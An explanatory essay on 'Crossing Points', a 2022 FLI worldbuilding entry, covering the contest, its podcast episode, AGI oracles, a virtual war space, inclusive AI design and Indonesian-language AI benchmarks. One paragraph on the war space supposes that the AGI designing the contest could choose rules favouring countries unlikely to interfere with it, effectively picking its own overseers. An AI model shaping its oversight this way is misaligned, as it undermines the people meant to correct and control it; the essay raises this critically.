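# The Imagine A World episode on Crossing Points, a future of inclusively designed AI

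## The contest, the podcast and the team

Crossing Points is a fictional account of the world in 2045, where artificial general intelligence exists and life has gone fairly well for most people. Five people living in the UK wrote it in 2022 for the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Crossing Points is mainly about how new technology affects people its developers never had in mind.

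Two members of the Crossing Points team discussed their world in a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 5 September 2023. The episode's web page, *Imagine A World* (2023), opens with five questions. How does who takes part in designing AI affect the future? Why isn't the design of AI already inclusive? Can technology solve every problem? Can human nature change? And would anyone want either of those things to happen? FLI adds that the ideas in the episode are not its own positions.

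### Why FLI wanted hopeful futures

Novelists and screenwriters use "worldbuilding" to mean working out a story's setting, including its history, politics and technology, and what can and cannot happen there. Anthony Aguirre, who helped devise the contest and was then executive vice-president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gave Star Wars as an example in the FLI podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In that world, faster-than-light travel is easy but AI is apparently hard, since the robots are no cleverer than people.

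The Future of Life Institute (FLI) applied the technique to the real world. Each contest entry, called a worldbuild, was a detailed fictional world presented through a timeline, two short stories, answers to set questions and a media piece. The world had to be plausible and aspirational, meaning one that people would like to live in. On the contest's home page, *Worldbuilding competition*, FLI explained that entries should be believable and consistent, but that teams could choose a hopeful course of events over the most probable one.

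Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* listed four aims. One was to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms, because films and books mostly offer dystopias. Aguirre compared society to a parent, who has to imagine dangers such as car accidents and lions but will never notice the child's opportunities if they imagine nothing else. His colleague Anna Yelizarova thought that hopeful futures are much harder to write than dystopias, because the writer needs an answer to each of the big problems that a dystopia can leave unsolved.

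FLI also hoped to find policy ideas, and an earlier worldbuilding meeting had given it some reason to. In 2019 it brought forty or fifty people together for the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where they came up with the idea of AI assistants that owe their user a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a doctor or lawyer to act in a client's interest. According to Aguirre, that idea led to two published papers.

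The third aim was to meet collaborators from outside FLI's usual circle, especially artists and writers. The fourth was better messaging. FLI worried that a vivid picture of a catastrophe makes people react to the possibility regardless of its probability, and turn against the technology altogether. The standard remedy is to pair the warning with something positive, but FLI found that it had little to offer, because so few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain. The contest was therefore partly a search for positive pictures that FLI could borrow from the winners. The winning worlds show what a good future might look like to the people who created them, and FLI did not ask how probable those futures were.

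### What FLI fixed in advance

Every team had to accept seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China keep a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- Problems remain, but there has been no major war and no other global catastrophe.
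- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as a human at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Yelizarova used much the same standard when she explained the rules. In the episode on the winning entry, Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, the podcast's host used a slightly higher one, defining AGI as a system more capable than a human at all tasks.

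FLI required every entry to assume that AGI arrives by 2040, that the world gets through the next two decades without a major war, and that India, Africa and South America rise. These assumptions in Crossing Points are therefore not the team's own forecasts or choices. FLI let entrants decide how AGI stays safe, who controls it, how the world avoids major war and what ordinary life is like. The team also chose its own people and places. One of its two short stories is about a family in Indonesia, a country that the ground rules do not mention.

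Aguirre admitted that the rules were in tension. AGI would let machines do most jobs, including intellectual ones, but FLI wanted a distribution of world power that a reader in 2022 would recognise. He saw it as part of the entrants' job to explain how both could be true. FLI wrote in a note added to the announcement in January 2022 that the rules were meant to push teams to work out how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. Several readers had replied to the announcement that no plausible story could satisfy the rules.

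### What a team had to write

The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045. For each year a team had to supply at least two events, such as an invention or a treaty, and one figure, such as a change in GDP. FLI marked down entries that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten. The two stories, of 750 to 1,000 words each, had to follow one person through a day in 2045. The media piece could be up to five minutes long and take any form except text, such as a picture, a video or music.

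Fourteen set questions, nearly all with a 250-word limit on answers, shaped the content most. The first was how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, given that it had existed for years without killing or enslaving humanity. Teams also had to explain how the world had avoided AI arms races and wars. They had to say whether wealth was spread more or less equally than in 2022, by how much and why, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Other questions covered whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, which human rights had become stronger or weaker in the US and in a second country, and how people found fulfilment.

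Entrants can name a mechanism in 250 words, but they have little room to defend it. People write books on questions such as "How has your world avoided arms races?" The format rewards breadth and internal consistency, which partly explains why winning entries contain so many institutions and inventions, each described in a few lines.

FLI opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and closed it on 15 April. It counted 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists, and the public then had about a month to comment before the judges ranked them. At that stage Jackson Wagner, himself a finalist, recommended entries to readers, including his own, in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The six worlds he described, which did not include Crossing Points, all became episodes of the podcast.

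FLI offered $20,000 to the winner, $10,000 to each of two second-place teams, $2,000 to each of five third-place teams, and $1,000 to each of ten fourth-place teams. The judges could also give up to five extra prizes of up to $2,000 each for anything they liked. These prizes total at most $70,000, while the advertised purse was $100,000. FLI also paid larger teams more, to avoid penalizing people for working together. Aguirre said the prize would double for a team of five.

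### The podcast, and which prize Crossing Points won

FLI made the series *Imagine A World* a year after the contest, with one episode for each of the eight winning worlds. It released the first two episodes on 5 September 2023, the second of which was on Crossing Points, and then one a week until 17 October. The host is Guillaume Riesen. When *In the Spotlight* (Lee, 2019) interviewed him, he was in the fifth year of a neuroscience PhD at Stanford. He also had a blog and a YouTube channel, and he juggled. Riesen mentions the same scientific background in the episode on the world named Core Central (Future of Life Institute, *Imagine*).

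The episode notes in the Apple Podcasts listing, Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), give a place for nearly every world:

| Worldbuild | Team size | Main idea | Place in FLI's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | 1 | Life extension, and tests that reveal an AI's intentions | First |
| Peace Through Prophecy | 3 | New ways of governing, with help from AI | Second |
| Core Central | 7 | One AI system for the whole world | Second |
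| AI for the People | 3 | Randomly chosen lawmakers, and talking with animals | Third |
| Hall of Mirrors | 3 | AI splits society into separate media bubbles | Third |
| Computing Counsel | 3 | AI advisers that improve people's decisions | Third |
| Digital Nations | 3 | Nations without territory | None given |
| Crossing Points | 5 | Designing AI with everyone in mind | Second |

The last row is probably a mistake. In the recording, Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, Riesen introduces Crossing Points as a third place winner, and the number of prizes supports this. FLI announced two second prizes, and the teams behind Core Central and Peace Through Prophecy have a good claim to them. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice published at the time by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, on 30 June 2022, reported a second prize for the team behind Core Central,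 which was then titled Meraki. If Peace Through Prophecy won the other, five worlds remain for the five third prizes, with Digital Nations and Crossing Points along with the three that FLI's notes put third.

The notes would be right only if FLI awarded three second prizes and four third prizes, which is possible, but nothing else suggests it did. A copying error is more likely, since FLI published the notes for Peace Through Prophecy on the same day and described that world as a second place entry in almost the same words. On Aguirre's scale, a team of five would get $4,000 for third place and $20,000 for second.

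### The five authors

Tashi Namgyal spotted the contest. He was a PhD student at the University of Bristol, working on giving people more control over deep generative models, AI systems that learn from examples to produce new images, text or sound. He also makes music, and one of his projects turned people's doodles into tunes. Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke were doing their doctorates in the same laboratory, the Bristol Interaction Group. Hanschke then thought of Susan Lechelt and Nicol Ogston, whom she knew from her undergraduate years in Edinburgh.

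Two members of the team, Czech and Hanschke, speak in the episode. Czech is American and came to computing from art and design. She took her master's degree in Japan, where she spent two years learning to make Noh theatre masks. She researches how to make technology accessible to older adults, including people with dementia. Hanschke was born in Germany to a German and Indonesian family, and she has lived in Cameroon and worked in Italy. She studies how the people who build AI handle their ethical responsibilities. Ethical guidelines tend to be abstract, so she uses storytelling and other methods to try to turn them into something developers can act on. She contributed the Indonesian story in Crossing Points, and she says she wanted to show small things happening all over the world instead of humanity moving in one direction.

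Lechelt researches the uses and consequences of emerging technologies at the University of Edinburgh, and has worked on how data-driven innovation can support artists and the creative industries. Ogston is a British civil servant who delivers welfare policy. The other four work on how people and computers interact, and they brought him in because they needed somebody who knew about politics.

The team is varied in nationality and upbringing but much less so in profession, with four researchers from neighbouring fields and, as Czech points out, no economist. The choice of speakers also affects what a listener can learn. Czech and Hanschke know accessibility and responsible AI first-hand, but when Riesen asks about Ogston's scheme for replacing wars with virtual contests, Czech can only reconstruct it from what Ogston had told them, and says it sounded to her like betting on sports.

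### The surviving record

The public record of Crossing Points consists of the contest entry on worldbuild.ai, FLI's notes to the episode, and the recording with a machine-generated transcript. All five team members created the entry, and two of them discuss it in the recording. The conversation took place later, because one of them mentions the cost of training ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than seven months after the contest closed.

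The transcript does not name the speakers, so only the context shows whether Czech or Hanschke is talking. It also misspells Riesen as "Reason" and Lechelt as "Lekelt", and has "I knew" for the Ainu, an indigenous people of Japan. A popular meat of the 2040s that combines chicken with bacon appears only as "chicken", so its real name is lost. FLI's page for the episode has errors too. It gives the names "Vanessa Hampshire" and "Nicole Oxton", while the notes on Apple Podcasts and on the podcast host Zencastr have Hanschke and Ogston. The transcript also has "Nicole Oxton", which suggests that somebody at FLI copied the name from it.

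## How AI is governed and used in the world of 2045

In Crossing Points, AGI exists but hardly anybody has it. It needs so much computing power that governments and large companies are its main users, and a UN consortium regulates it heavily. Most people use simpler AI tools, which interested the team more.

In the Future of Life Institute's recording, *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?*, Riesen summarizes part of the world and then asks his guests about it. They usually explain the thinking behind it and add few facts. Only Riesen describes the UN consortium, the AGIs that advise governments, the origin of the most popular tutoring software, the new kinds of meat and the changing fortunes of artists. Czech and Hanschke don't dispute any of this. They add the reasons AGI is rare, a link between automation and cash payments to everyone, and a version of the team's peace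 scheme that differs from his.

### Few AGIs, and who uses them

The team deliberately made AGI scarce. One guest says that AI runs in data centres that consume a lot of energy, but people tend to imagine it everywhere because they think of it as living in the cloud. She had heard that ChatGPT cost $100 million to train, and she considered it nowhere close to AGI, so she wondered how much a real AGI would consume. Her example is a training cost, but the story depends on AGI being expensive to run as well.

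The scarcity of AGI eases the tension that Aguirre admitted in the ground rules. If every company and household had an AGI, a team would struggle to explain why the US, the EU and China were still roughly level. This balance is easier to believe if there are only a few huge machines. So is regulation, because an inspector can find a power-hungry data centre more easily than a program on a laptop. The drawback is that AGI mostly serves organisations that were already powerful.

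The Future of Life Institute asked every team to say who held national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and how advanced AI had changed that. In Crossing Points, the US and EU governments consult AGI oracles, which are AGIs that predict the outcomes of policies. Riesen does not say whether China has one, or whether a government must publish the forecasts or act on them.

The oracles' effect on politics would depend on those details. An oracle might predict that a tax cut will raise both employment and inequality, and politicians would still have to decide whether they wanted that. But if only the government picked the questions and it kept the answers secret, it would gain a large advantage over the opposition and the voters.

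According to one of the guests, ordinary people know about AGIs roughly as they know about the state or the economy. They deal with AGIs only in limited, well-defined settings. They can also watch AGIs debate philosophy on television.

The UN consortium is the vaguest of these institutions. Neither Riesen nor his guests say who belongs to it, what it can forbid, or what it does when a government refuses to cooperate. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle the arrival of advanced AI, gives a more detailed proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The project would build AGI itself and hold at least a short monopoly on developing it. With no rival close behind, the developer could slow down or pause for a few months, ban especially dangerous uses, and more easily guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI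 system. The proposal also aims to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, and it favours a coalition of democracies.

In Crossing Points, a UN body regulates several AGIs that others run, including one for the US and one for the EU. It has no monopoly on AGI that it could use to slow development, and it depends on its most powerful members to give it access. However, a UN body could include China, which the ground rules made one of three powers in balance. A club of democracies would have excluded China and given it a strong reason to build its own AGI.

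### A virtual war in place of a real one

Ogston, the civil servant on the team, came up with its most unusual institution, an answer to FLI's question about how the world had avoided wars. In Riesen's summary it works like this:

1. An AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes, and chooses places that lower tensions between countries.
2. Control of this AGI becomes a cause of conflict in its own right.
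3. The AGI, having predicted this, creates a virtual war space.
4. Countries compete there for shares, which give them control over how to update the AGI.

Riesen does not say what the stockpiles contain, but food, fuel and medicine are all plausible. A country with a nearby grain reserve and two routes to the sea, for example, has less to fear from a blockade and less reason to seize a strait.

The second step is easy to believe. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a company is unlikely to turn AGI into something like world government, because its own state can watch it and take it over by force. A government-led project faces no such constraint at home, but other countries could still restrain it by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts needed to make chips. Countries would have similar reasons to restrain the stockpile AGI, since a change in where it sends grain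 could matter as much to them as a treaty.

Czech says people start the virtual war with shares and stake them, rather than winning them as Riesen describes. If Russia and China were at war, everybody in the virtual space would have a share to put behind one side or the other, and this backing would turn into virtual assets for the two sides to fight with. Riesen suggests it sounds like Risk, the board game about conquering the world, and learns that Ogston loves it.

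The two versions would produce different winners. India and China start with an enormous advantage if every person has one share, but a group of small states could beat either of them if every country has one. Czech also does not say what the winning side gets, so her version doesn't explain how the contest settles who controls the AGI.

Czech wants a contest because, she says, humans evolved to be aggressive, and a competition with real stakes might absorb some of that aggression. She mentions the Olympics as an earlier attempt, but it is not an encouraging one, since the two world wars forced the cancellation of the Summer Games of 1916, 1940 and 1944. The higher stakes in Czech's scheme could make matters worse, because a country would find it much harder to accept losing its say over where its food reserves go than losing pride at the Olympics.

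Riesen does not ask why the loser would accept the result, and the guests do not say. Both sides would have to get at least as much from the result as they could expect from war. Suppose countries A and B both want control of the AGI, and full control is worth 1 to each. A would win a real war with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 0.2. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to A and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to B. If A gets between 0.5 and 0.9 of the shares and B gets the rest, neither has anything to gain by fighting.

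This is the best argument for Ogston's idea. Countries can divide shares in any proportion, so a peaceful deal exists even though they are fighting over a single machine. But nothing in the scheme ensures that the contest produces a division both sides prefer to war. If A plays badly, or too few people back it, A may end up with 0.3 of the shares and would do better by going to war.

The winner of a dispute can also use its shares to change the AGI's updates. Because those updates can move stockpiles and trade routes, the loser may be weaker when the next dispute comes. A country that expects this has a reason to fight now, while it still can. To prevent that, the scheme would need to limit what a majority of shares could change, or penalize countries that walk out.

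Another entry, by the HARMONIC AGI Team, also imagined a virtual-reality substitute for the competitive drive behind wars, which it called "upper realm visioning". But it added an international military collaboration able to disarm and disable other countries' weapons. That raises the question of who controls the collaboration, but it gives a losing country a reason to accept the result. Neither Riesen nor his guests mention anything similar in Crossing Points.

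The other weakness is that the AGI designs the contest that decides who may alter it. A system clever enough to foresee a conflict over its control could probably also foresee who would win under each set of rules, so choosing the rules would come close to choosing its overseers. This could happen without the AGI plotting it. If it aims to keep the stockpiles stable, it has a reason to prefer rules that favour countries unlikely to interfere with it.

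The UN consortium could approve the rules, but nobody in the episode connects it with the war space. It would be safer for countries to write the rules themselves and have someone other than the AGI count the shares. The AGI would then only warn of coming trouble, which would still be useful.

The team saw the war space as an example of a wider principle in Crossing Points, which is to change people's surroundings and leave the people as they are. Some of the other winning worlds let people alter their own desires directly. When Riesen asks the guests about this, one finds it almost dystopian, and imagines making more money by switching off the part of her brain that tells her not to use people.

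### Robots and the manual labor revolution

In one of the two short stories, a household robot cooks, cleans and harvests the plants growing in the attic. The people in the house have little left to do except give it instructions. Across the economy, AI and robots lower the value of manual labour, which leads to what the team calls the "manual labor revolution".

The name suggests an uprising, but Riesen and his guests never say who took part, when it happened or what the participants demanded. The guests say it led to a wider universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or work requirement. They looked for places where UBI was already working and wanted to know how a society could look after people who would not have jobs.

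One guest credits Lechelt with the history behind the idea. Household appliances such as the washing machine helped cut housework from almost 60 hours a week in the 1900s to 18 by 1975, which is one reason more women took paid jobs. The washing machine freed people to earn a wage by taking over unpaid work, but the robots of 2045 that can cook and clean take over paid work too. A cleaner who loses a job to one gains free time but loses an income, which is why the team needed UBI in the story.

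The same guest adds that automation creates "invisible labor". Somebody has to maintain, update and charge the machine, and this work usually falls to women and carers. The household with the robot in the attic would have these chores too, and a count of only the hours spent cooking and cleaning would miss them. UBI would pay people the same amount whether or not they did this work.

### What people do with their time

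The team expected people to find fulfilment in creativity, self-improvement and each other's company. With machines doing more of the work, people would ideally have more time to socialise, help others and volunteer.

The most popular personal AI tutor is SkillJump, which gets to know its users and recommends things to learn that would bring them closer to their goals. It started as a system for training a company's employees. When the company failed, an activist collective took over the system and made it into a tool for the public.

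Riesen likes this origin story, which fits the team's interest in people who adapt technology for purposes its makers never planned. But companies train staff to be more useful to the company, so the collective would have had to change what the software recommends as well as who could use it. It would also have had to pay for the computing. The tutor's detailed records on its users would include their ambitions and failures, and the collective presumably inherited these with the software. Riesen and the guests don't discuss any of these issues, although ownership of personal data is a major dispute in 2045.

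Much of the learning and play happens in virtual reality. One guest compares it to a far more immersive internet, where people's locations and bodies don't limit what they can try. For example, people go rock climbing with equipment that gives feedback to their muscles.

### Food and the arts

Most meat in 2045 is a mixture of lab-grown and plant-based material. Producers use AI-assisted gene editing to develop new textures and flavours, and one very popular product combines chicken and bacon. An outbreak of cattle disease in the 2030s sped up the change.

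Riesen asks whether this has changed how people think about animals. Czech doubts it, and expects attitudes to shift slowly and unevenly. Her example is whale meat in Japan, which is part of Ainu culture but which she says most of the country would rather not eat. She expects there will still be committed vegans in 2045, but no mass change of mind. People in Crossing Points therefore eat differently because beef became risky and the alternatives became tasty. This makes the new diet more believable, since it requires no moral conversion. The change may also be less secure, because people who never objected to farming cattle could go back to beef once the disease was gone.

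Artists do badly at first because AI lowers the value of creative work. Critics also complain that it produces cookie-cutter media by predicting what people will like. Then the systems improve and begin to make real contributions to culture, including new types of creative work. Handmade things come back into fashion, and there is strong demand for what the team calls "slow creative labor". AI tools also track who contributed to a film or a song, so people with small parts get credit.

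By the end, creative workers seem to Riesen to be doing better than many others. He asks whether the team meant this as a rebuttal to pessimism about AI and art, and Czech says that for her it was. She bases her hopes on the way Japan preserves its traditional crafts, which she saw while learning to make Noh masks. She also mentions the Arts and Crafts movement, which championed handmade goods in an age of factory production. People value a mask partly because somebody made it by hand, but nobody feels that way about hand-washed dishes, as Riesen remarks, and so the revival of crafts does little for other manual workers.

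Czech's examples support a narrower conclusion than the story draws. Handmade goods are slow to make and therefore expensive, and she says that governments need to support handicrafts, which suggests that customers alone may not keep them going. The revival would also help artists who make physical objects more than it would help illustrators and composers. Buyers can see and touch the work in a mask or a pot, but an AI can produce a file that looks or sounds much like an illustrator's or a composer's. The tracking tools would matter more to those artists, but only if the credit came with money.

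### What has improved by 2045, and what has not

The world of 2045 has had no major war, as FLI required of every entry. The team's own additions are more modest and domestic: robots that do much of the drudgery, a wider UBI, a good tutor for people who want to learn, and artists who have recovered from a bad start.

Other things have gone less well. An advanced medical AI still cannot understand an Indonesian grandfather's dialect. An anti-technology group in America sometimes turns to terrorism. Many democracies use a trust index, which Riesen thinks the team loosely based on China's social credit system, and the story presents it as mostly good. People also need a monitored data system for basics such as getting goods and using a passport, so living privately is hard, and would-be immigrants face discrimination if the system has no data on them.

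## The case for building AI with people usually left out

In the Future of Life Institute's recording, Riesen describes an Indonesian grandfather who uses a very advanced healthcare AI and complains that it still doesn't understand his dialect. Riesen asks whether AI could one day give designers enough foresight to prevent such failures. Czech and Hanschke doubt it, because they think the failures come from how people build technology.

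### Why the same people keep getting left out

Hanschke first argues that developers usually train AI on records of the past, so it learns the world as it already is. Suppose a hospital has few recordings of patients who speak a minority dialect. A model trained on the hospital's recordings will understand these patients poorly, so they will use it less, and the next model will have little more of their speech to learn from.

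Czech says developers often think about accessibility only after building the product. She blames an ableist society, one that treats people without disabilities as the norm. This frustrates her because a feature that helps one group tends to help everyone. Subtitles, for instance, help deaf viewers and anyone watching on a noisy train.

Developers sometimes ask Hanschke whether they are "ethical now", but she doesn't think the work is ever finished, since nobody knows what people will need in the future. Czech adds that designers' ideas keep changing too. Designers once followed a medical model of disability, then aimed to make disabled people independent, and now pay more attention to how everybody relies on others. An app for someone with dementia, for example, may also have to suit the daughter who helps with it.

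Users sometimes solve the problem themselves. Czech mentions research on players with impaired vision who swing the hero's sword in *The Legend of Zelda* to find out what is around them, much as they would use a cane. The guests love the example but don't want designers to rely on that kind of ingenuity.

Hiring a more varied team may not help much either. One guest credits Namgyal with the remark that diversity in AI often means getting different people to "be more like us". If new engineers have to assimilate, the company gains little from what they know about other ways of life. Czech advises people in power to act the first time someone with less power asks for fair treatment. Riesen compares this to turning up the gain on voices that are harder to hear. That still leaves disputes between excluded groups that want opposite things, which the guests admit are difficult to manage.

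### What developers should do instead

No team can represent every section of society, so Hanschke recommends participatory design, which means designing a technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Czech concedes that PhD students have more time for this than companies with a product to sell. However, *Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on Scandinavian case studies, concludes that working with users early lowers costs later. In one case, developers changed how a model presented its probabilities to match what farmers expected. A few partnerships can't show that participation usually saves more than it costs, but it plausibly could, since changing a sketch is cheaper than rebuilding a finished product.

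The guests also want developers to pay people properly. They notice that the people most worth hearing aren't obsessed with technology and have other things to do. Czech says academics like her often ask a community what it wants and needs, then give people a five-pound voucher for a shop nobody there has visited. She wants researchers to pay people for their time and opinions, and to find ways of compensating them besides money.

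Hanschke's most demanding request is that developers ask whether AI is the right tool at all. She thinks they often treat it as the solution to every problem, and end up covering a structural problem with a "band-aid". Czech agrees, having found in her research with communities that people often need better transport or a change of policy more than technology. A nurse who speaks the grandfather's dialect might help him more than a better medical AI would. But a company that sells medical AI has a financial incentive not to reach that conclusion.

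### Would AI still fail the grandfather?

Riesen doesn't say which dialect the grandfather speaks, and Indonesia has more than 700 languages. *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared AI models on six tasks, including reading comprehension and causal reasoning, using Indonesian test material and professional translations of it into 19 of the country's local languages. The models did noticeably worse in many local languages than in Indonesian, especially in those with little digital text.

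Aji and Cohn also compared polite and casual speech. Javanese speakers use a polite register, Krama, with parents, bosses and sometimes strangers, and a casual one, Ngoko, with friends. Every model did better in Ngoko on every task, so a machine speaking respectfully to a Javanese grandfather would have to use the register the models handled worse. Aji and Cohn suggest this is because Ngoko is more common in the available data. That explanation fits Hanschke's argument, although they found no such consistent gap in Sundanese or Madurese.

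Newer models are much better with written text. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human baseline by more than 10% on multi-step questions about Indonesian culture, asked in Indonesian. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) compared how well models recognise sentiment or emotion in regional-language texts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.890 and 0.877 on the two sentiment tests and 0.770 on the emotion test, where 1 is perfect. IndoBERT, a smaller specialised model, scored 0.807, 0.824 and 0.659. The results show that a general model can now outperform a specialised one in these languages, though recognising sentiment is far easier than taking a medical history.

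Medical tests come closer to the story. For *HealMed* (2026), 23 physicians and other medical experts helped prepare 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. The researchers then tried 14 models on the multiple-choice and logic questions. They compared accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu with accuracy in English and five other languages that have more digital text:

| Models | Points lost in Thai, Swahili and Zulu |
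|---|---|
| Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| Three models specialised in medicine | 13.6 to 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, an open model | 26.8 |

*Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?* (2026) covers Indonesian, which *HealMed* did not, and reports that open models, even those with medical training, got substantially worse at questions about medical scans when asked in Indonesian. The pattern was similar in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria. According to *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), one of the most capable models answered clinical questions competently in Hausa, and the failures came from small models of the kind that poorer clinics run on their own machines.

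Whether AI understands a patient increasingly depends on which model the clinic can afford. That fits Crossing Points, where most people use simpler tools. But it doesn't explain the grandfather's trouble, because his tool is supposed to be very advanced.

Speech is a better explanation, since he probably talks to the tool. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models on 5,404 questions about real recordings from Southeast Asia. In one task, the model had to tell apart four speakers played in a row, such as a Batak, a Javanese, a Sundanese and a standard Indonesian speaker. The best model was right 41.5% of the time when it could choose from a list and 34.1% without one. A model can understand an accent without being able to name it, but comprehension was uneven too. On questions about the content of regional Thai speech, the best scores were 69.4% with a list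 and 48.7% without.

A model that does well with text may also do worse with speech. *SEA-HELM Audio* (Adila, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on the same tasks presented as text and as synthesised speech in five languages, including Indonesian. With speech, accuracy fell by 9 to 18.5 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and by 20 to 43 on following instructions.

At the current rate of progress, it would be surprising if a leading medical AI still failed to understand a major Indonesian dialect in 2045. The small gaps in *HealMed* are also evidence against Hanschke's doubt that AI trained on historical data could overcome most of these problems. More general training seems a likelier reason the gaps are small than participatory design with Zulu speakers. The case for participation is stronger on questions that no medical exam covers, such as how the grandfather wants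 a machine to address him and whether he would prefer a nurse.

### The heavily unplugged

The anti-technology group in Crossing Points calls itself HUMEN, short for "heavily unplugged men". Its most extreme members live off the grid in tiny homes, and some commit terrorism. Riesen says it overlaps with today's anti-vaccine movement and with QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. He asks whether the AGIs prioritise de-radicalising these people.

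Czech answers with an idea she credits to Lechelt, a fan of Jamie Bartlett's book *Radicals*. Radical groups have existed in every age, she says, and they often show where the status quo is failing people. Their visions may be flawed or even dystopian, but their complaints can still be worth hearing. When people refuse vaccines, she wants to know why they don't feel vaccines are for them. She also accepts that if people have free will, some will form radical groups. In the story, others take the group's concerns about data seriously, and a wider debate develops about ownership and consent.

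This works only if listeners separate the complaint from the belief. If a family refuses a vaccine because a clinic once treated them badly, their refusal is evidence about the clinic, not the vaccine. The sensible response is to improve the clinic and keep offering the vaccine.

If society ignores peaceful privacy campaigners for years and then starts a debate after a bombing, other groups will learn that violence works. Society can avoid this by taking the same complaint seriously when people first raise it peacefully, and participatory design is one way to hear it early.

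### The trust index and people without data

The unplugged have a reasonable concern about data. People in Crossing Points can hardly buy goods or use a passport without a system monitoring them. Hanschke says users need such services but have no time to read the privacy fine print, which even people in a computer science department don't fully understand. Czech admits she is careless with her own data. She says people see what is at stake only when something goes wrong, as when somebody stole her mother's identity.

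Would-be immigrants have the opposite problem, since the system has no information about them and people discriminate against them as a result. Yet Riesen says the trust index reduces isolation and increases trust. The index is probably modelled on China's social credit system, a collection of official schemes that reward or penalise people and companies according to their records.

The index would help people with high scores but put people without scores at a disadvantage. Without an index, a landlord choosing between two possible tenants knows little about either, so a newcomer has a reasonable chance. Once the other applicant has a high score and the newcomer has none, the landlord will probably choose the one with the score, even without any dislike of foreigners. This disadvantage grows as more people rely on the index. Members of HUMEN who live off the grid would presumably have no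 score either, so the index could shut out people who already distrust the system.

Riesen asks whether the index is the good end of the data-privacy spectrum. Czech says it raises the question of who owns data and whom people trust with it. She also discusses server location, noting that British universities, for example, want some research files kept in the UK or Europe because the US government might get access to servers in America. These concerns are real, but addressing them doesn't help people who have no record.

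The argument in Crossing Points implies that the designers of the index should have worked with migrants from the start. Migrants might have asked for a rule that a blank record can't count against anyone, or for a way to let a local person vouch for them. Riesen and his guests don't mention any such protection.

### Why the authors would leave human nature alone

As with the virtual war space, the team preferred to change people's surroundings. One guest says that if anything they wanted to preserve human nature, and that there isn't just one human nature to preserve. Riesen connects this with disability. If steps keep a wheelchair user out of a library, the library can add a ramp, and nobody has to "fix" the visitor.

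The comparison explains why the principle matters so much to people who study accessibility. Whoever decides which human traits need improving will probably judge them against their own. Namgyal dislikes how hiring requires newcomers to become like everybody else, and altering people's desires could then impose the same conformity more thoroughly.

But surroundings change people too. People who know that a trust score depends on good behaviour will behave differently, and after twenty years the new behaviour may be part of their character. Some people also want to change themselves. A person who takes medication for depression is altering how they feel, and few would call that inhumane. The authors' worry is most convincing when somebody else chooses the change or makes it hard to refuse, and that could as easily be true of a compulsory trust index as of a brain implant.

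### Who tells the Indonesian story

Hanschke wants readers to ask "whose voice is narrating this story?" when they encounter any imagined future. In Crossing Points, the Global South (the poorer and formerly colonised countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) appears mainly through the Indonesian family. Hanschke based this portrayal on her own half-Indonesian family and her time in Cameroon.

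That gives the story a real connection to Indonesia, but all five authors lived in the UK, and neither guest mentions asking anyone in Indonesia to help with it or comment on it. Digital Nations, by contrast, was written by three people who were all based in Kenya at the time, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes on that episode. The rise of India, Africa and South America in Crossing Points doesn't reflect the team's own judgement either, because the Institute required it of every entry. Crossing Points argues for participation, but from what is known of how it was written, the team seems to have imagined the people it wanted to include rather than consulting them.

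### Does participation change anything?

AI companies have asked the public for input on their models. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gathered principles from members of the public and trained a language model on them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later attempt to use public input to improve the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

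OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time, though OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

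The participants therefore changed the rules for a very widely used AI system, although OpenAI did not measure whether its models behaved differently afterwards. They had much less control over the process. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the proposals and made the final decisions, and it never asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. Participants also had to read English, which would exclude many Indonesian grandfathers.

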